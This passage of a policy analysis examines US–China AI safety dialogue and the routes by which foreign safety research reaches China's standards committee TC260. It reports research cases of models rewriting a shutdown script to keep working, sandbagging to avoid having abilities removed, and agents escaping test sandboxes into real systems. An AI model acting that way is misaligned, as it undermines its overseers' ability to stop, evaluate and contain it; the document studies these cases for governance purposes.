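Another way to choose topics is to look for what the two countries already say they agree on. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, including Ding, did this in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own rules. They read them in the original languages and sorted the contents using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents.

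A comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong or moderate overlap on several points. Both countries' documents express concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support involving many kinds of organisation in governance, and treat AI as a possible means of improving safety.

However, the two sides may use the same words and still disagree. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners. Officials would find out which he meant only when they tried to write a joint rule.

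In September 2026 Kimmel published a poll in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He asked seven former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in track II dialogues on AI safety, to score twelve topics from 1 to 5. They scored each topic for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues' work.

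Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than 50 percent chance of productive talks:

- nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already agreed a statement in 2024;
- using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software.

The track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. Four topics ranked highest on feasibility and value combined: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

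Thirteen people are too few for small differences to mean much, and Kimmel found them through his own contacts and their referrals. None of the seven former officials had served in China's government. The gap between the groups is still believable. The officials had seen talks fail over matters unrelated to the agenda, while people in unofficial dialogues rarely need a government to sign anything.

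### Where the three approaches disagree

All three approaches are compatible with starting with definitions and accident reports. Bucknall and colleagues rate protocols as the least risky, both countries express concern about unreliable systems in their documents, and Kimmel recommends that the governments first discuss incidents they have observed and what they learned.

The biggest disagreement is over weapons. Kimmel's respondents put AI help with making biological and chemical weapons near the top, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint tests in these fields could give away specialist knowledge. Some of the conflict disappears if officials only discuss the danger. They can agree that a chatbot should not help terrorists make a nerve agent without showing each other their test questions. But Kimmel wants the talks to progress from easy exchanges of information to "genuine technical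 and political cooperation", which would bring back the risk of revealing specialist knowledge.

Open-source software raises a similar difficulty. Neither side has to reveal the code, since it is already public, but a newly discovered security flaw is secret, and anyone who knows about it can use it in an attack until someone fixes it. Each government would have to trust the other to report flaws it might prefer to keep for its spies.

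### Seatbelts and built-in safeguards

Ding's distinction between simple and complex nuclear safety devices is another way to sort AI safety work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests that the distinction could help people judge technical proposals such as permissive action links for AI. A laboratory can use a published safety test without seeing anyone else's model.

An American evaluator could publish the tasks, marking scheme and software for testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer. A Chinese laboratory could then download them, run the test on its own machines and decide whether to publish the score. Nobody would have to travel or share a model. This already happens to some extent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites other researchers' finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests use methods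 shared with American and British evaluators.

The test will give comparable results only if both laboratories run it in the same way. If a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, a laboratory that allows one attempt has a 10 percent chance of seeing a success, while a laboratory that allows ten has a 65 percent chance. The evaluator can easily specify the number of attempts, but it is harder to write down how to tell a model that cannot do the task from one that has the wrong tools or a badly worded prompt. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may include the questions in their training data, deliberately or not. Shared tests therefore need to be replaced regularly.

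An incident format is even simpler because it only lists what a government should report after an accident, such as the time, the type of system and whether it is still running. But people must be willing to fill it in. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they have to use their planned incident line in an emergency.

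A hard case is removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model that anyone will be able to download. The United States has a strong interest in this, because a criminal anywhere could use a Chinese model once it is public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists durable removal of such knowledge among the urgent research problems.

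To help a Chinese company remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, American engineers would have to know how the company trained the model and on what text. They could then filter that text or alter the finished model. To test the result, they would retrain the model on a little specialist biology, as an attacker might, and start again if the knowledge came back quickly. They would also have to check that the model could still help with vaccines and other legitimate research.

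If Americans helped a Chinese company remove weapons knowledge from its model, much of the work would depend on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell whether the model has lost a piece of knowledge or merely stopped mentioning it. The company would also reveal secrets about its training methods, and the Americans would reveal which facts they thought most useful to a weapon maker. Knowing how to remove one skill without damaging others could help the company train better models in general. Its engineers might also suspect that the American software had left a backdoor in the model, since companies are already supposed to look for backdoors under the Chinese standard on generative AI.

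Publicly downloadable models make the problem a little easier than it was for warheads. American engineers can test a safeguard on a Chinese model that is already public and publish the result, without seeing the company's secrets or revealing an American model. But they cannot change the model's original training data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful filtering of that data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

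AI researchers also start with more contact than weapons scientists had in the 1990s. Bucknall and colleagues show that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and kept that position in their data, although most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. This contact is probably less useful for the hard case than it looks, because university researchers write many of the joint papers, while the people who know how to train the most advanced models mostly work for competing companies.

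### Watching the other side's testers

In aviation, the FAA watched Chinese officials certify a Chinese airliner to assess the officials themselves. In an AI version, American specialists would watch a Chinese team test a Chinese model against Chinese rules, and Chinese specialists would watch the American equivalent. The observers would not need a copy of the model. They would look at how hard the testers tried to make it misbehave, how they handled borderline results, and whether anyone could overrule them.

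The two governments would first have to decide whom to observe. In aviation, the FAA and the CAAC both employ specialists and can keep an aircraft on the ground. For AI, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government yet has an institution that can evaluate models and also has authority over national security. Observers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory would see capable testers who cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The people who conduct registration tests have real influence over releases, but observers would see them marking answers about socialist core values.

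The subject of the test would determine how much the visit exposed. Observers of a cyberattack test would see which weaknesses the testers look for and how they get a model to perform at its best. The observers might also learn what an unreleased model can do. A test of whether a model lies about a harmless task would reveal much less. The hosts could reduce the exposure further by running an already public model on a computer set up for the visit.

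Software could replace part of the visit. Bucknall and colleagues discuss verifiable audits, which let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate, and secure test environments, which keep the test data private. A Chinese laboratory might use these to prove that a particular model got a particular score. The proof would not show whether the test was good or whether the testers had tried hard enough, which is what an observer visits to find out.

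Another difficulty is that AI models change quickly. The FAA spent four years observing the certification of one jet, and a company may replace an AI model several times in that period. Observers would therefore need to return often and focus on the testers' competence rather than on any one model.

The Chinese side also had a clear reason to accept American observers in aviation, because it wanted approval for its aircraft. But Chinese AI companies don't need an American safety certificate to offer a model for download. Without a comparable reward, China would have little reason to admit foreign observers. American officials were similarly reluctant in 1994, when they refused to show Chinese visitors the Nevada Test Site.

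### Would non-technical talks be enough?

Discussing non-technical subjects, as RAND prefers, would avoid most of these difficulties. Besides incident reporting and risk management, RAND suggests discussing danger thresholds and the practical experience of running a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND published its argument in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how to do it.

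Another objection to sharing safety work is that a rival may take more risks with safer technology. American officials feared, for example, that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks on them. If Chinese AI became more dependable, China's armed forces and operators of critical systems would be more likely to use it. That could make China a stronger competitor, or it could cause a crisis if the military relied on a system that was somewhat safer but still not safe enough.

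The objection applies more to some kinds of work than others. A built-in safeguard makes a model easier to deploy, so it could well speed up a release. A developer who tests a model only learns how dangerous it is, and a bad result is a reason to wait. An incident report might lead a government to slow deployment or repair a fault. Built-in safeguards are therefore the most likely to help a rival move faster, and Ding's theory suggests they would also be the hardest to share. RAND's analysts accept that some non-technical talks could also help a rival move faster, so avoiding technical subjects would reduce the problem but not remove it.

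One objection to RAND's argument is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND's analysts partly agree, but answer that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI research speeds up. Their answer has become more important as the gap has narrowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best downloadable models, many of them Chinese, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Sharing a technique that gives a three-month advantage would therefore give up a large part of the lead. But secrecy also gains less time than before, and an accident in those months could do lasting damage.

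The same document gives a more direct reply, that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence. But its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, which shows that people from competing companies are willing to support the idea publicly. The document adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Where that is true, engineers could make systems safer by applying what is already public, without either country giving away a new technique.

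Safety talks may also benefit the side that fears losing its lead. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials will presumably hope to learn as much about American systems, so this argument will not reassure people who mainly worry about leaks.

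The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments share AI research, define urgent safety concerns, and explore how to pace development. An agreement on pace would address the worry about faster AI development, but each government would have to check what the other's companies were training, and the methods for verifying that are still at an early stage.

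RAND's approach has a longer-term drawback. Conversations about frameworks can build some trust, but they give engineers little practice solving technical problems together, the kind of contact Ding found necessary for complex devices. The scientists Camp and Bachman want in unofficial talks could get some of that practice by working together on a harmless test, such as one that checks whether a model admits it failed to finish a task. They could do this without involving weapons or an unreleased model.

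## How outside safety research can enter China's standards

American and Chinese scientists could write an excellent test together, but Chinese companies would have little reason to run it unless a regulator or standards committee adopted it. Foreigners have six ways to reach the people who draft China's standards. They can hold seats in TC260's working groups, comment on public drafts, publish research, work through international standards bodies, find Chinese partners, or contribute to meetings and reports organized by third countries.

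### Company seats in TC260

In 2016, TC260 let several foreign technology companies, including Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM, take part in drafting standards, The Wall Street Journal reported. Before then, such companies could generally only observe the committee's work. China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, provides for foreign-invested companies (those registered in China with foreign owners) to take part in standards work on equal terms. This provision does not cover foreign universities or nonprofits.

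Company members can influence a standard earlier than other outsiders. They can discuss a proposal before SAC approves it, offer engineers for the drafting group and comment on working drafts. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm among WG9's members. It does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic, which know a great deal about testing frontier models but do not offer their models in China.

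These rights are narrower in practice. The US Trade Representative has complained in annual reports that foreign companies cannot always vote in TC260, struggle to take part in drafting, and cannot join some groups, such as the one on encryption. In April 2026 the American Chamber of Commerce in China asked officials to consult foreign businesses more widely on AI, according to Caixin Global's *US Firms in China Face Rising Compliance Burdens, AmCham China Says* (2026).

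Foreign companies' share of seats across all of China's national standards committees has also fallen. According to official figures that SESEC compiled, they held 3,517 seats (6.0 percent) at the end of 2023 and 3,333 (5.4 percent) in mid-2025. The percentages imply that the committees added about 3,000 seats in those eighteen months, while foreign companies lost 184. Foreign companies still sat on 58 percent of the committees, and SAC presents this as broad and deepening participation. But with about four seats on each of those committees, they can explain technical points but cannot outvote the other members.

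TC260 does not publish who wrote which clause, so outsiders could not tell whether a clause came from a foreign engineer's suggestion. Foreign companies join mainly to protect their access to the Chinese market. When participants in the Zhuhai meeting argued against making the agent standard mandatory, some of their reasons, such as the risk to innovation, could have come from any company. Having more foreign companies take part would not necessarily make the safety rules stricter.

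### Public comment

Anyone can comment on a draft national standard, including researchers with no office in China. In June 2026 the Chinese government published a draft code of practice for associations that write their own standards, and accepted comments until 2 August. SESEC (2026) collected European views for a joint response. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) did the same for its members and told them they could also write to the Chinese authorities directly.

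The draft code is relevant to AI safety because it would require associations to give foreign-invested members equal participation rights. Chinese associations had published more than 122,000 standards by the end of 2025. An association could try out a new safety test with far fewer formalities than a national committee, and SAC could later turn the result into a national standard.

Public comment is weak mainly because it comes late, when a working group has already settled much of the text. Foreigners also need time to find and translate a draft, and the drafters do not have to accept their objections.

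The clearest foreign success in influencing a Chinese standard came in 2004, when China indefinitely postponed WAPI, a mandatory wireless encryption standard, after American companies and officials objected. The threat of a trade dispute backed their objections, and safety researchers have no such leverage. They also wanted China to drop a requirement, and there is much less evidence that foreign commenters have persuaded TC260 to add one.

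The agent standard gives outside researchers a better chance to contribute than most standards do, because other governments can comment on it through the World Trade Organization and it will have an English version. An outside evaluator could propose a specific way to test the planned emergency shutdown, which would be more useful to the drafters than a general request for stronger safety.

### International standards

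The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write computing standards through a joint committee, JTC 1. JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members, including China and the United States, and an ANSI employee manages the committee. China has a mirror subcommittee that follows the work of JTC 1's AI subcommittee, SC 42, and prepares Chinese versions. Outside researchers take part through their own country's standards body, so an American does not have to deal with TC260 to work on a text that China may later adopt.

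China has already adopted one of SC 42's main standards, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and less than a year later China issued it as a recommended national standard, GB/T 45081-2024. China declared this an identical adoption, which means a translation with at most minor editorial changes. TC260 had done the same years earlier with ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known international standard on information security.

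The AI management standard covers procedures. A company must set an AI policy, make people responsible for carrying it out, assess risks and effects on people and society, and audit its own work. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and gives no method for measuring the danger. A developer could follow it and never test whether a model copies itself. The Chinese version came from the mirror subcommittee rather than TC260, so it is separate from the numerical tests companies use when they register with the CAC.

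A standard that deals more directly with severe risks is now in preparation, and the American committee INCITS is seeking contributors, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, supports the project. If ISO and IEC publish the standard, China could adopt it as quickly as it adopted ISO/IEC 42001. But international standards often take about three years to develop, and a committee that needs agreement from rival countries may again agree only on procedures.

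China also wants to influence these texts before it adopts them. In spring 2026 TC260 set up a study group, SG1, to compare Chinese and international cybersecurity standards and promote Chinese proposals abroad. Li Tieyan, Huawei's chief AI security expert and vice chair of a European standards group on securing AI, briefed TC260's members on international trends, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). A foreign standard that China adopts may therefore already include Chinese engineers' ideas, which makes adoption easier but reduces outside influence.

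### Published research, and a traced example

Drafters can use a published paper or open test without asking its author. They have a reason to look for such work because the explanatory note for a national standard must cover similar foreign standards. Publishing works best before a project starts, when someone has to produce the first draft.

TC260's third governance framework, from September 2026, contains the best evidence that outside safety research enters China's standards. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, TC260 describes models that ignored a user's instruction to shut down and continued their task by modifying or disabling the shutdown script. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, had published an experiment with the same details in 2025. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one.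 OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the shutdown script so it could finish the problems.

The script is the important detail because someone thinking about loss of control in general might well predict that an AI would resist shutdown, but would have no particular reason to mention a script. Palisade's test had one because of how its researchers built it.

TC260's next example is a model that recognises a test and "strategically" lowers its performance. English-speaking researchers call this sandbagging and commonly define it as strategic underperformance, which is close to a literal translation of the Chinese phrase. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British evaluator, reported that several models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. The link to Apollo is weaker than the one to Palisade, because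 other laboratories later described similar behaviour.

The last example is a model that broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve its test score. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face two months before TC260 published the framework. But *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic had also got into companies' systems from supposedly secure test environments, so TC260 may have had more than one incident in mind.

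TC260 doesn't name a study for any of these examples. Its drafters may have read a news story rather than Palisade's paper, or a Chinese team's replication of the experiment. That TC260 borrowed from foreign research is therefore an inference, though a strong one for the shutdown script. In its first framework, TC260 warned of loss of control only in general terms, and it added the specific examples after foreign researchers and companies had published them.

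### Similar ideas that were probably not borrowed

Chinese texts often resemble foreign ones with no sign of borrowing. TC260 published its passage on deception and self-copying in February 2024, a few weeks before the Beijing red lines on the same dangers, so it cannot have taken the passage from them. Both groups may have been reading the same research.

Naming the same severe risks is also weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone who worries about capable AI is likely to think of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* compares the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework with rules from Europe and a company in the United Arab Emirates. It attributes their agreement on what to test more to "a shared instinct" than to a common ideology.

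| Outside idea | Chinese text | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | GB/T 45081-2024 | Proven, since China declared an identical adoption |
| Experiments on shutdown (2025) | TC260 framework 3.0 (2026) | Strong, from the detail of the script, but TC260 names no source |
| Research on sandbagging (from 2024) | TC260 framework 3.0 (2026) | Fairly strong, from the wording |
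| Beijing red lines (March 2024) | TC260 technical document (February 2024) | None, since the Chinese text came first |
| Singapore Consensus on loss of control (from 2025) | TC260 framework 1.0 (2024) | None, since the Chinese text came first |

### From a framework to a standard

An example in a framework does not bind companies, but it can lead to a standard. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that TC260 wrote the second framework mainly for Chinese officials, standards bodies and developers, not for foreign readers. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks.

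If TC260 follows the same pattern, the months after September 2026 are a good time to publish tests that match the third framework. In the second framework, TC260 proposed keeping data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets and fitting AI systems with "circuit breakers and one-click control". Someone still has to work out how to check these measures. A test like Palisade's would show whether a model interferes with the off switch, and Chinese drafters could use it without adopting any foreign law or political principle.

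### Chinese universities, institutes and Concordia AI

Working with a Chinese partner can take an idea further than publishing it, because the partner can explain and defend it in meetings that foreigners do not attend. On paper, Zhou Bowen is the best-placed partner because he heads both WG9 and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI, which partners with his laboratory, has also published research with the Carnegie Endowment. Its founder, Brian Tse, was once an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. A foreign researcher who works with Concordia could therefore reach the people who run the working group through a few introductions.

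The evidence of foreign influence so far is mostly in China's AI safety institutions and ideas. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Foreign statements about extinction risk and Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park made the subject more respectable in China. Well-connected advisers such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan then built an organisation that suited Chinese politics.

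Singer and colleagues see this as evidence that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. But the association mainly represents China abroad, and they suspect that the government supported it largely to take part in international discussions. By mid-2025 the association had not led to strict testing of Chinese models.

Good research can also fail to reach officials on either side. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, points out that nothing feeds the joint glossary from Brookings and Tsinghua into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. The essay proposes liaisons between unofficial dialogues and both NIST and TC260. It adds that Chinese institutes' closer ties to the state give them more influence than Western ones have, but also make foreign colleagues wonder whether they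 speak for themselves.

European researchers may find such work easier than Americans do. In June 2026, European and Chinese standards experts discussed energy-efficient computing at a workshop in Europe. SESEC reports that they agreed the most urgent task was to measure the same things in the same way, and that they preferred to try this in pilot projects before accepting each other's results. Two laboratories could run a similar pilot by giving a public AI model the same test and comparing their scores.

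### Reports and meetings hosted by third countries

The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, had 88 signatories from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing loss-of-control risks. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, has a similar purpose. Experts summarise the research, and governments, including China's, have nominated members of its advisory panel.

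A Chinese drafter may find it easier to cite such a document than a paper from an American company, because Chinese scientists helped write it and a neutral country or an international panel backs it. But the organisers decide whom to invite, and China's drafting procedure does not require anyone to consult their reports. The influence is therefore indirect and early, as it was after Bletchley Park. No passage in a Chinese standard clearly comes from either report.

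### Chinese legal limits

Since 2017, a foreign nonprofit working in mainland China has had to either register an office with the police or have a Chinese partner file a temporary activity with the police. Chinese organisations may not accept money from a foreign nonprofit that has done neither. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities have separate rules, so a university usually has an easier path than an independent safety institute. Researchers do not need permission to publish a test from abroad.

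China's data laws matter more for joint testing. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, and officials are still defining what that includes in many industries. Under rules from March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave China without an assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Test scores for a public chatbot should qualify for this exemption, but a list of weaknesses that an AI agent found in a Chinese power company's network very likely would not.

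Secrecy law is harder to plan around. The revised state secrets law of 2024 also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could harm an agency's work if they leaked. The counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, protects documents and data related to national security and interests, a phrase with no clear limit. A Chinese colleague who shares an unpublished draft standard with a foreigner could therefore be taking a serious risk. Chen (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post that the American chamber of commerce also remained worried about national security rules, though it saw gradual progress on cross-border data.

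### American legal limits

American export controls generally do not apply to published information. If an evaluator in California posts a test online, any Chinese company may download it, even one on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations.

Giving unpublished technical advice is riskier than publishing research. The US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, Zhipu in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's AI safety association, in March 2025. An American who gives any of them such advice may need a licence. An exception the department made in 2022 and revised in 2024 covers some technology that companies share while writing standards for publication. Lawyers would need to check whether it applies to a particular meeting of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and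 to the technology discussed there.

Researchers with federal money also face the National Science Foundation's ban, and would face the wider grant rules if Congress's block lapses. A university that avoids federal money for a project may still have to explain the project to Congress, as Galveston's experience with Wuhan suggests.

Tension between the two countries has also affected contact over standards. ANSI reported in 2026 that China's certification authority had suspended follow-up inspections of factories in the United States for its compulsory product mark. But ANSI made its annual visit to China that year and submitted comments on the draft code for associations.

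These US and Chinese laws restrict private work more than public work. The more a project depends on personal contact, unpublished drafts or access to a model, the more permissions it needs. Tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by working together, is therefore harder to share than tests that anyone can download.

### Would outside help support censorship?

Foreign experts who help TC260 are helping a committee that requires chatbots to uphold "socialist core values". A company that joins a drafting group may be named in a standard that includes political tests, and the Chinese government could cite this as evidence that foreigners approve.

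Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing to work on tests with no obvious use in censorship, such as one that checks whether a model disables its shutdown script. If they publish the test independently, they also don't have to sign anything or endorse the rest of a standard.

The problem is harder with safeguards against tricks that get around a model's refusals. The same engineering that keeps users from extracting instructions for a nerve agent may also keep them from getting answers about the Tiananmen crackdown. American researchers could focus on measuring dangerous abilities and leave refusals to Chinese companies, but this would not address the weakness that American testers found in DeepSeek's safeguards. Anyone who helps with refusals has to decide whether making weapons instructions harder to get justifies making censorship somewhat more effective.

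### Would it help Chinese companies compete?

A Chinese developer that meets an international standard may find it easier to sell its models abroad, and foreign research could save it the cost of inventing its own tests. These commercial advantages are separate from any capability spillover. American developers would benefit too if customers in other countries accepted one set of tests instead of demanding several. Foreign customers could also use a common test to reject an unsafe Chinese model, which is hard to do when every company chooses its own tests.

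A company may pass a test on paper and ignore it afterwards. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is particularly vulnerable to this because it mostly covers a company's procedures. Sharing tests of the models themselves helps because outsiders can repeat them on any model the company makes public.

### Ranking the routes

The order below reflects both how easily an independent foreign research group can use each route and how likely that route is to lead to a severe-risk requirement in a Chinese standard.

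| Rank | Route | Openness | Likely effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published research and open tests | Very high | Moderate | Details of foreign experiments in TC260's third framework |
| 2 | International standards | Moderate, through a national standards body | Moderate, but slow | Identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 3 | Chinese partners | Low for Americans, higher for others | Moderate, possibly high | WG9's chair heads a laboratory that tests for severe risks |
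| 4 | Company seats in TC260 | Closed to groups without a company in China | Low to moderate | Foreign members in WG9, but no traceable safety contribution |
| 5 | Public comment | High | Low | WAPI's postponement, which needed trade pressure |
| 6 | Third-country reports and meetings | Moderate, by invitation | Low and indirect | Bletchley Park's influence on Chinese advisers |

Published research ranks above international standards here because the international text that China adopted contains no severe-risk test and the new frontier standard may take years. International standards could still reasonably come first, since they are the only route proven to have put an outside text into a Chinese national standard. Chinese partners might have the greatest effect if Zhou's working group adopted his laboratory's tests, but it has not yet adopted any for severe risks. For a company that already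 sits in WG9, that seat would rank much higher than fourth.

The routes also work better together. A foreign group could publish a shutdown test, a Chinese laboratory could run it on Chinese models, and a WG9 member could then propose it for the agent standard, citing results from both countries. The drafters have until the end of 2027, and such a test would be most useful if published before their draft goes out for public comment.
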